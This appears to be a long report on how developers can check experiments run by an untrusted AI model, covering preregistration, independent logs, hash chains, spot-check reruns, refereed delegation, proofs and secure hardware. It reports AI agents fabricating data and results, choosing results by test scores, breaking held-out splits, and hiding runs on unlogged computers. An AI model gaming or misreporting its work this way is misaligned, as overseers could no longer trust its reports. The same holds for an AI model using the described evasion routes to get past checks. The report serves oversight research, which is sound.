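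Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have had mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, perhaps because investigators registered the promising trials early.

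Some psychology journals go further with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain some of the gap, and the benefit of preregistering without a promise of publication is less clear. A developer could similarly set the model's reward by judging its plan before the result is known, so that a null result would not reduce that reward. This would remove one motive for a false report, but not any motive unrelated to reward.

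There is clearer evidence that trial reports depart from their registrations when nobody enforces them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared reported outcomes with registered ones for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Even with openly declared changes counted as correct, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The reports included only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23, and two journals rejected every letter. The problem has lasted, since Prieto and colleagues put the share of trials with discrepancies at about a third in broad assessments.

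A registration that nobody compares with the report therefore does little. But COMPare also provides evidence that the comparison is feasible. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess, far less time than a trial takes to run, and the team learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. In a protocol for AI models, the checker should compare every report with its registration and reject any report that fails the comparison.

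### When experiments are cheap

A large clinical trial is hard to run in secret before registering it, but an AI model might run its experiment in minutes and then register what worked as its prediction. The plan would be accurate and the reported run would follow it exactly, so only a complete log of the model's runs would expose the earlier ones.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost of an experiment is a reason to preregister it. Expense used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try, and now something else has to. Vaccaro quotes economists who disagree, doubting that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others can cheaply rerun published code, but this only reproduces the flattering result that the author chose to publish and doesn't reveal the versions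 the author abandoned.

The number of possible versions also grows when the subject is an AI system. Vaccaro's catalogue lists 31 free choices, many of which have no counterpart in research on people. A researcher can change the model or its version, the randomness of its output, its memory, its tools, the wording and order of its instructions, and how long it may work on an answer. The researcher can also drop refusals, count them as answers, or keep asking until the model complies. Each option may be defensible, so a checker reading only the final paper would find nothing wrong.

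Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index Vaccaro used. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning that the number pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies, reported "consistent evidence" of human-like anchoring, and appeared to have checked robustness carefully.

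Researchers using Vaccaro's template state the exact model version, the date of access, the full text of every prompt and the rules for excluding answers. If another model does the grading, they also state its version and instructions. Anyone who plans to test several models must name them all in advance and report them all. Researchers also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts first is legitimate, but it makes the result from the registered prompt weaker evidence, because the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected answer.

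### A test on a model that nobody has yet

The template still relies on researchers to disclose what they tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a method that makes part of that disclosure unnecessary. Researchers develop the whole procedure on current language models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so nobody outside the company that makes it could have adjusted the procedure to suit that model.

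To see whether this prevents p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result), Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which the desired result was false. In one, language models judged whether AI had written any of 100 peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before language models were widely available, so the right answer was none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no treatment between the two days, so the second should have been lower about half the time. The researchers applied 11 combinations of prompts and settings to 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to judge the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs.

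Of the successful hacks, 17 of 23 (74%) on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) on the food logs failed on the next model released. A researcher who deliberately registered the most promising combination would have done somewhat better in some settings, but the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

These percentages should be compared with how often any combination succeeded. In the published results for the food logs, about 24% of all usable scores reached the 53% line. A combination that had just succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, so searching for it gained the researcher almost nothing. Most of the hacks that survived probably did so by luck, helped by a lenient line. A conventional statistical test would have required 59%. Searching did help on the reviews, where past successes carried over 26% of the time but only 12% of all usable scores reached the line.

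Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had succeeded on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The registration did not list GPT 5.4 among the models already tested, which the paper discloses in a footnote. This omission doesn't seem to have made the result look better, since all five combinations that had succeeded on GPT 5.3, the model before GPT 5.4, also failed on Grok 4.20.

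The protocol is useful only if it doesn't also suppress real effects. When the researchers resampled the food logs so that the second day really was lower more often, measurements with the next model confirmed the effect about as often as repeat measurements with the same model. The wait is also short, since someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model. Waiting without registering would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one combination that worked.

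The method only applies when a language model is the subject of the experiment or does the measuring. Seven combinations are also a small sample, and both tasks involve choosing between only two labels. AI developers in particular face a further difficulty, because their untrusted model may have access to the next model before its release or may even have helped to train it. In the running example, the developer could have the untrusted model register its training method and then apply that method to a small model that the untrusted model has never had access to.

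### Plans kept and broken

Tying the plan to the run makes the plan harder to backdate. The run logs for *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* contain the hash of the committed rules, so someone would have to fabricate hours of logs to forge the order of events. The paper reports that one smaller set of runs carries a flag for uncommitted file changes, most plausibly because a script for reading the results was still under development. It also discloses that the rules for the first series date from the middle of the run, before anyone had read the results. The abstract reports that one of the formally registered predictions, about how a narrator's style would affect a model's verdicts, was false.

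Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, describes more serious breaches. Marincat trained 60 small systems, each made of four cooperating modules, to test whether restricting what each module can read helps the system solve new problems. The plan was to evaluate the systems only after all 60 had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as it finished, so results were visible early. Marincat then corrected a count in a file from 1,224 to 2,448, which did not affect the results. In the main comparison, all 12 matched pairs favoured restricted reading, by a median of about 85 percentage points, and seeing results early could hardly have produced an effect that large. But Marincat did not keep some of the records that would let an outsider verify the account.

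When a human researcher with a reputation to protect admits deviations from the preregistered plan, the rest of the paper becomes more believable. The same admission is weaker evidence from an untrusted model, which could admit small deviations to make a false claim look credible. The checker should use the deviations log to judge how much each admitted change weakens the result, and look elsewhere for changes the model did not admit.

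### Objections

Preregistration can seem too rigid, because a study can fail by a margin that hardly matters scientifically. The study that preceded Marincat's formally failed because its median accuracy was 0.6988 and the registered minimum was 0.70. The minimum should still stay fixed, because a researcher who may move it by 0.0012 after seeing the result may be tempted to move it further. The researcher can report the near miss and run a new study, as Marincat did. Plans can also contain branches, such as Vaccaro's example of a plan that adds context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder questions if it is above 90%. Some true findings will still fail on technicalities, and the developer has to accept this loss of completeness.

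Preregistration also fits only part of research. In the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Odd Erik Gundersen surveyed 20 leading AI journals and found that none offered registered reports. Gundersen thinks they should, but only for experiments that test a definite hypothesis. Registered reports are no use for theoretical work or for the exploration that produces hypotheses. Vaccaro replies that preregistration doesn't forbid exploration and only requires researchers to label it. This answers the worry about stifling discovery, but exploratory findings still lack the protection that preregistration gives. Much of a capable model's value may lie in findings nobody asked for, and a developer could rely on those only after turning them into predictions and testing them.

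*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public registry combined with a journal for negative results, and concludes that it is probably not a very good idea. It would take up good researchers' time and depend on wide participation, and it might draw attention to dangerous lines of work. These objections are weaker inside a single developer, where the untrusted model can write the plans and the registry can stay private.

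False assurance is a more serious problem. People may trust a study because it was registered, even if its author experimented before registering or chose a poor measure of deception. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie about earlier trials, but argues that an auditable record makes lying riskier. That deters only liars who have something to lose. A related trick, registering many plans and mentioning only the successful one, is easier to stop. Thomas and colleagues point out that public registries flag near-duplicate plans or publish every plan after a delay. A developer can require the model to submit all its plans to one checker, who will then know about the ones it doesn't mention.

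A sealed plan also can't show that the experiment took place. The untrusted model could register an excellent plan, skip the experiment and make up the number 120 an hour later.

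## Recording experiments so that a checker can see what was done

To rule out an invented result, the developer needs a record of the experiment that doesn't come from the model that reported the result. In the running example, the record would include the exact code of the training method and grading program, the version of the small model, the training data, the 500 questions, and the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a computer's "random" choices). It would also include all 500 answers from each round with their grades, every run that crashed or gave a disappointing result, and the time of each step.

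Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A checker who has only the code can see how an experiment could have gone, but can't tell what happened when it was run.

### Who writes the log

A log written by the model is only another of its claims. In one test from *SciIntegrity-Bench*, AI agents had to analyse a file of sensor readings that contained column headings but no data. One agent wrote in its output that it had loaded 2,400 rows, and in its report it gave vibration and temperature figures for machines that appeared nowhere in the file. In another test, an agent that couldn't reach an outside service made up the service's reply, including usage statistics. Either record would look to a checker like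 evidence of real work.

The surrounding system should therefore write the log. A harness is the program that runs an agent, passing its requests to tools and returning the results, and it usually keeps a record. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that most agents use simple log files that malicious tools can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

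This still leaves the harness as the only source of evidence about what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Records can also have unintended gaps. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, so the log looked complete when it wasn't.

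The proposed remedy is a second log, called the ledger, which a separate program keeps outside the harness. The ledger contains every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Another program compares the two logs. Anything only in the ledger is an omission from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log is an addition or alteration. With comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones.

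Reading the harness's log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with the ledger. In a separate test without the ledger, one AI model detected 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%. A weaker checker therefore gains more from having a second log than from reading one log more skillfully, because comparing two logs takes very little intelligence.

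The ledger has to cover actions as well as messages. In 14 further runs, the researchers set a harness to change failed test results into passes before the results reached the model or the log. The messages in the ledger therefore contained the false results, but its record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The comparison rules also need testing against someone trying to beat them. An AI model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 false entries past the original check, all through one gap. With a one-line repair made after the first 50 attempts, the check caught all of the next 50.

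### Chained entries

Chaining log entries with hashes makes later edits visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that computes each entry's hash from the entry's number, its contents and the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 40 records 150 deceptive answers in the first round, and someone later changes this to 170 to make the improvement look larger. Entry 40's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Updating the stored hash changes entry 41's own hash too, so the forger has to recompute every entry up to the end of the log.

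A forger who edits the log can quickly recompute every later hash in the chain. The checker therefore needs a copy of the latest hash, saved before the edit and kept somewhere the forger can't reach. If the log has changed, recomputing the chain will no longer give the saved hash.

A checker can also confirm that one entry belongs to a large log without reading the rest. The system hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is included, the system supplies the few other hashes needed to compute the final hash from that entry. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes. Public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites use this structure.

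But a hash chain protects only the entries put into it. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar chained log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

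### Runs outside the record

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this limit. If an agent could have broken a rule without leaving a trace in any record outside its control, the available records would be the same whether or not it did. They therefore cannot establish that the agent always complied. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because an unrecorded action changes none of the signed entries. Showing that the agent broke a rule is easier, since one well-documented violation is enough.

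To show that an untrusted model tried only one training method, the record has to cover all the computing the model can use, including rented servers and any other AI agents that will run code for it. If the model had access to a second, unrecorded computer, it could try 20 methods there and run only the winner on the recorded one. The log would be accurate and its chain unbroken, but the result would still be the best of 20.

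The simplest way to achieve this is to give the model no other computing. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 runs so that it could reach the outside only through the logging software, and no other connection succeeded. Some AI research systems lack this protection. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that The AI Scientist had minimal sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the computer and the internet), which led to "several unexpected outcomes", and strongly recommends strict limits. A developer can also compare the log with the machines' total processor time. If the processors were busy for 40 hours but the logged runs account for only 25, the other 15 hours need an explanation.

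Physical experiments are harder to record because a log of readings doesn't show what the instrument was measuring. A thermometer can send its readings straight to the log, but the log can't show that the thermometer was in the right flask. The laboratory would also need calibration records, numbered samples, perhaps video, and leftover material that someone else can measure. Ding and colleagues describe early robot scientists that logged their hypotheses and the origin of their data in machine-readable form. They also mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reportedly made dozens of inorganic compounds, and note that later scrutiny focused on how it had identified them. Raw measurements let other scientists redo such an analysis, although they may still disagree about what the measurements mean.

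### What a finished paper leaves out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. To keep the systems from relying on memorised answers, they invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets), letting test data leak into training, choosing a flattering measure of success, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

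In the benchmark test, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets, which had coded names and five levels of difficulty. When the instructions included the best previous scores, which were higher on easier datasets, The AI Scientist chose from the easiest level 47.1% of the time. Without those scores, it did so 18.0% of the time, close to the 20% expected from choosing evenly across the levels. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82.4% of its selections it took the first four on the list.

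To detect leakage, the researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. A method that hadn't seen those labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system appeared to train on the test data. But in 7 of 40 runs, a system used only part of the data or generated its own, and three of these runs reported a perfect score. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either.

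The systems could also choose between two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. The researchers had made one give lower scores by adding errors to the test labels. Neither system showed any sign of favouring the higher-scoring measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

The last test examined how each system chooses which of several candidate experiments to develop or report. Good practice is to choose using training and validation data and keep the test data for a final check. The researchers took sets of five candidates whose ranking was the same on all three kinds of data, then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. The share of choices that went to the candidate with the best training and validation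 scores fell from 82.0% to 31.5% for The AI Scientist and from 78.5% to 43.5% for Agent Laboratory. The AI Scientist had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but it chose that candidate 49.0% of the time once the reversal gave it the best test score. The test scores of experiments selected in this way will tend to be too high.

For the central comparison, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each failure. Half contained the failure, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

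| Failure | Correct judgments from the paper alone | Correct judgments with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was therefore almost useless for finding these failures. With logs and code, the share of flawed projects the auditor caught rose from 47.0% to 78.3%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44.3% to 30.0%. Even then, if one project in ten were flawed, the auditor would flag about 8 flawed projects and 27 sound ones out of every 100 it audited. The researchers had planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, so the comparison measures how much an accurate log helps. An untrusted model that could falsify its own log would be harder to catch.

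Both systems date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on current systems. Two later studies examine some of the same problems. *SciIntegrity-Bench* gave seven newer models similar opportunities to cheat and found no use of test data during tuning, no selective choice of measures and only one bad choice of benchmarks in 21 runs. But when data were missing, 81% of runs had problems. Newer models may have learned to avoid the best-known forms of cheating without learning to stop when a task can't be done honestly.

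Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, found less reassuring results when they compared reports with code for 96 projects by a different AI research system. The two didn't match in 28 projects, including seven with leaked data. The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 projects, but in eight of these the code didn't do what the report described. Shen and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor, which caught all 28 flawed projects but flagged 94 of the 96 in total. Shen and colleagues' own system, which breaks a report into separate claims and looks for the code behind each one, caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 others.

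### Reading a long record

A complete record may be far too long for a weaker checker to read, and relying on a language model to read it all is unreliable. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's *SciCoQA* (2026), the best of 22 models found only 46.7% of 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, and long inputs made the task harder.

A checker has much less to read when experiments are recorded in a fixed format. If every run has the same fields for its method, data, seed and outcome, an ordinary program can count the runs and list any that the report omits. *RegCheck* (2026), a tool for comparing preregistrations with finished papers, similarly splits the comparison into four steps and uses a language model mainly for the one that requires judgment.

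A program can also compare the plan with the code, which matters because an agent may write down a rule and then break it. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes using an AI research program to build a system that recognises songs at live concerts. Meiklejohn told the AI program to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the AI program had paired recordings and then divided the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in both the training and test data, paired with different recordings.

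Meiklejohn's second attempt had a stricter written method, which reserved 25 recordings for a final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still developing its approach, because only a label in a file marked them as reserved. The method also ruled out assuming that the first and last 90 seconds of every track were composed and the middle improvised, but the code assumed this anyway. Later work loaded 131 files left over from the abandoned projects, although this hardly affected the results. Meiklejohn concludes that a natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce it.

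Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw the same problem when they had AI agents attempt four research projects. In all three projects that failed, the code drifted from the plan. In one, training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one.

Each rule should become a test that runs automatically. To enforce Meiklejohn's split, a program would list the performances in the training and test data and stop the run if any appeared in both. Reserved recordings would stay locked until the log contained an entry releasing them. The untrusted model could write these tests itself, as long as the checker confirmed before the run that each test matched its rule. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) applies a similar idea to published claims, and its tests found that one paper stated a setting that the paper's released code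 didn't use.

Summaries are safer if every statement points to the log. The log should also link back to the summary, so that the checker can see which runs were left out. In the system studied in Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), each number in a report must come with a file name and a quotation from that file, and a simple program checks that they match. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs and flagged none of the 74 correct ones. But it caught none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those, usually by calculating the answer from the code, though two of its objections rested on wrong calculations. These experiments used small programs. For larger ones, the checker would need to rerun at least part of the code.

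## Confirming a computation without repeating all of it

A log can record which program ran and which numbers came out, but the checker may still want to run the program again to confirm that it produces those numbers. In the running example, putting the 500 questions to the trained small model a second time takes little computing, so the checker should do it. However, if the untrusted model had secretly trained the small model on the test questions, repeating the test would still give 120 deceptive answers. The checker therefore also needs to know how the small model was trained, and training takes far more computing to repeat.

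### Rerunning random segments

Training a neural network takes many small steps. At each step, the program takes a small batch of data and slightly changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to do better on that batch. A step depends only on the batch, the weights before it and a few other stored values. The checker can therefore rerun steps 5,001 to 5,050 without running the first 5,000.

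In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a verification system that relies on this fact. A scientist first posts a blueprint that fixes the data, the network design and the training procedure. During training, the scientist saves checkpoints (copies of the weights and other stored values) that divide the run into segments of 50 steps, and commits to them with one hash for each pass through the data. The verifier then picks ten segments using randomness generated after the scientist made the commitments. For each segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, reruns the 50 steps and compares the resulting weights with the committed ones. The verifier also trains a reference model under the same blueprint and checks whether statistics about the scientist's weight updates resemble those from the reference run.

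Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network, each with at most about 500,000 weights. They made some runs dishonest by reversing part of each update, corrupting part of the training data, or stopping training early and faking the rest of the record. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed updates or corrupted data. It accepted 31–47% of runs with the last 10% faked, 2–4% with the last 30% faked, and none with the last half faked. These figures are close to what the spot-check formula gives for ten random draws. SciCheck also rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one kind of network, an image classifier, and none for the other two. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dishonest runs caught with the share of rejections that were deserved, was between 0.91 and 0.98. A perfect check would score 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

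Almost all of this accuracy came from rerunning segments. The statistics didn't help detect faked records, because the forger had copied them from genuine training. The reference run also used most of the computing. Verifying one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the network again, while rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. SciCheck therefore doesn't save computing on a single run, although one reference run can be used to check many submissions under the same blueprint. A design that uses less computing might drop the statistics and keep only enough of the reference run to learn how closely honest reruns agree.

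A scientist who tampered with only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), would usually escape this spot check, since the chance of drawing that segment was between 1.5% and 12% in these experiments. The segments must also join up into one run that ends with the submitted model. The checker could confirm this by comparing hashes, but Nguyen and colleagues leave that to a fuller implementation. They also didn't test records forged specifically to survive a rerun. Earlier researchers tried such forgeries against Proof-of-Learning, the scheme from which SciCheck takes the idea, and found that they could take less computation than honest training.

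### Why identical runs can differ

Comparing the weights is difficult because the same steps don't always give exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips, which do most of the computing for neural networks, split long sums among many small processors. The order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software and how many inputs the chip processes together.

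The usual response is to set a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the rerun's final weights and the committed weights, as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. The verifier reruns segments of the reference training and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest discrepancy. For the image classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a result can be off by up to 84% of the distance the weights moved and still pass. In one case, a segment passed although the forger had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because the discrepancy was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

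A checker may be able to avoid using a tolerance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models with widely used software and found that repeated runs matched in every bit if they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work among chips, and batch size (how many inputs the chip processed together). The only exceptions came from a few routines in which processors add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every bit of what several types of Nvidia chip would compute.

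A log should therefore record these settings. Only the batch size normally changes during a run, and recording it takes one number each time the model processes a batch. The checker can then insist on an exact match, so a dishonest party can't blame a discrepancy on rounding. Cankaya's experiments were on running trained models, so they apply more directly to the 500-question test than to the training. If the checker can't reproduce the settings, an approximate comparison may be good enough. *TOPLOC* describes a compact fingerprint of a model's internal values that tolerates differences between chips. In its tests, the fingerprint detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the number format, with no false alarms.

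### Two runs and a referee

If two parties each run the whole computation, a checker can settle any disagreement between them by rerunning a single step. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed this method, called refereed delegation, in 2011.

Suppose the job has a million steps, and the two parties start from the same state but report different results. The referee asks each for a hash of its state after step 500,000. The parties diverged in the second half if the hashes match, and in the first half otherwise. The referee then asks for hashes at the middle of that half, and so on. Each comparison halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so about 20 comparisons narrow the dispute to one step. The parties agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The referee reruns the step and rejects the result of whoever got it wrong.

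The referee doesn't have to understand the job or be able to run all of it. This suits a weak checker, since comparing hashes takes no judgment and running one step takes little computing.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning, where a single state can take up many gigabytes. Hashing the state of a model with eight billion parameters (weights) takes about 15 seconds, so hashing after every step would be very slow. Instead, each party saves perhaps 100 checkpoints over the whole run and sends all their hashes at once. When the referee finds the interval in which the parties diverged, the parties rerun it and save 100 checkpoints within it. A million-step job needs three such rounds, and the reruns add about 1% to each party's work. The referee then narrows the dispute from a training step to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication.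 This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Results must match exactly here, not just within a tolerance, because a harmless rounding difference early in the run would look like the start of the dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. On one data-centre chip, running a one-billion-parameter model took 58% longer with the library, and training it took 67% longer. For an eight-billion-parameter model, running took 98% longer and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) 126%. The library supports only one number format and one chip per party, whereas large models train on many chips at once. Parties with identical chips and software might avoid the slowdown, if Cankaya's findings also hold for training.

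The method guarantees a correct result only if at least one party is honest. If both parties report the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee reruns nothing. If they report different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want parties that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre. The parties only have to run a given program, so a developer could hire two unrelated cloud companies and wouldn't need a second AI model. But the assumption that at least one party is honest would be doubtful if copies of the untrusted model administered both companies' machines.

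### Cryptographic proofs

A succinct proof of computation lets one party, the prover, convince a checker that a computation was done correctly without the checker rerunning it. The prover expresses the computation as a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and shows that they satisfy the equations. The proof is called "succinct" because checking it takes much less work than running the computation.

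Much of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and a technique called sumcheck lets a checker verify a sum without adding it up. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, labelled in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, add up to 17. The first two add up to 8 and the last two to 9, so an honest prover sends the line p(X) = 8 + X, which gives p(0) = 8 and p(1) = 9. The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 17.

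A prover that claims a total of 20 has to send a false line, such as 8 + 4X. The checker then picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the line's value there. The false line gives 28 and the true one gives 13. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the checker picks the crossing point, the prover must then defend a false claim about a sum half as long. With 2²⁰ numbers, 20 rounds reduce the claim to a single value, which the checker can compare with the prover's commitment. In real systems, the checker picks from an enormous range of numbers, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

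Producing these proofs now takes much less work. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the work of producing a proof at 10,000 or more times that of the computation itself. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a language model's output as to compute it. For a 32-billion-parameter model processing 4,096 tokens (word fragments), proving takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) announced FlashProve, which has proved outputs of a model with 400.7 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process the same text in ordinary use.

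Proving training still takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that needs two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a training run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. Proving the 500-question test would cost only about $3 per round at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, if each question and answer took 400 tokens.

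A developer with reliable machines has little use for such a proof, because it could repeat the test at least 40 times with the computing needed to produce one. A proof is more useful to an outsider who can't have the model's weights, or to a developer that no longer trusts its own machines. If AI agents administer the developer's cluster, a rerun there is only as reliable as the agents, but the checker could verify a proof on one small computer that no agent has ever had access to.

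The proof may cover a slightly different model from the one in the experiment. Because of the rounding problem, current systems mostly prove the computation of a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. These differences could easily change a few of the 500 answers, so the developer would have to use the whole-number version throughout the experiment. Song's system instead checks random parts of the ordinary computation and allows for rounding, but with its default settings it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules.

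### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips have a protected area that the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs a statement containing the hash, using a secret key certified by the manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the agreed program's hash. The program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs to the signed statement, which ties the result to the run. This method slows the computation far less than a cryptographic proof would, so it is also practical for training.

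In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, which it ran on secure hardware (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Normally, either an outside evaluator has to give the developer its test questions, which could then leak into training, or the developer has to give the evaluator the model's weights. The pilot ran the confidential tests on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected environment, so the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. The partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

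The developer in the running example could use the same arrangement to keep test questions away from the untrusted model. The questions and the small model would go into the protected area, and only the score and the signed statement would come out.

But the checker has to trust the hardware. Song lists what this trust covers, including the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side channels (leaks through such things as timing or power use). In the pilot, the protected environment was a Google Cloud product, so the evaluators also relied partly on the engineering of the company whose model they were testing. Ordinary users may accept these risks, but the risks are more worrying if the untrusted model is very good at finding security flaws, because one unknown flaw in the chip could invalidate every statement it has signed.

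### Signed records for research papers

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose making signed records a condition of publication. "Nonrepudiable" means authors can't later alter or deny what their computation produced. Keita and Homan point out that conference checklists rely on authors' own answers, and that reviews of submitted code test only whether it can run.

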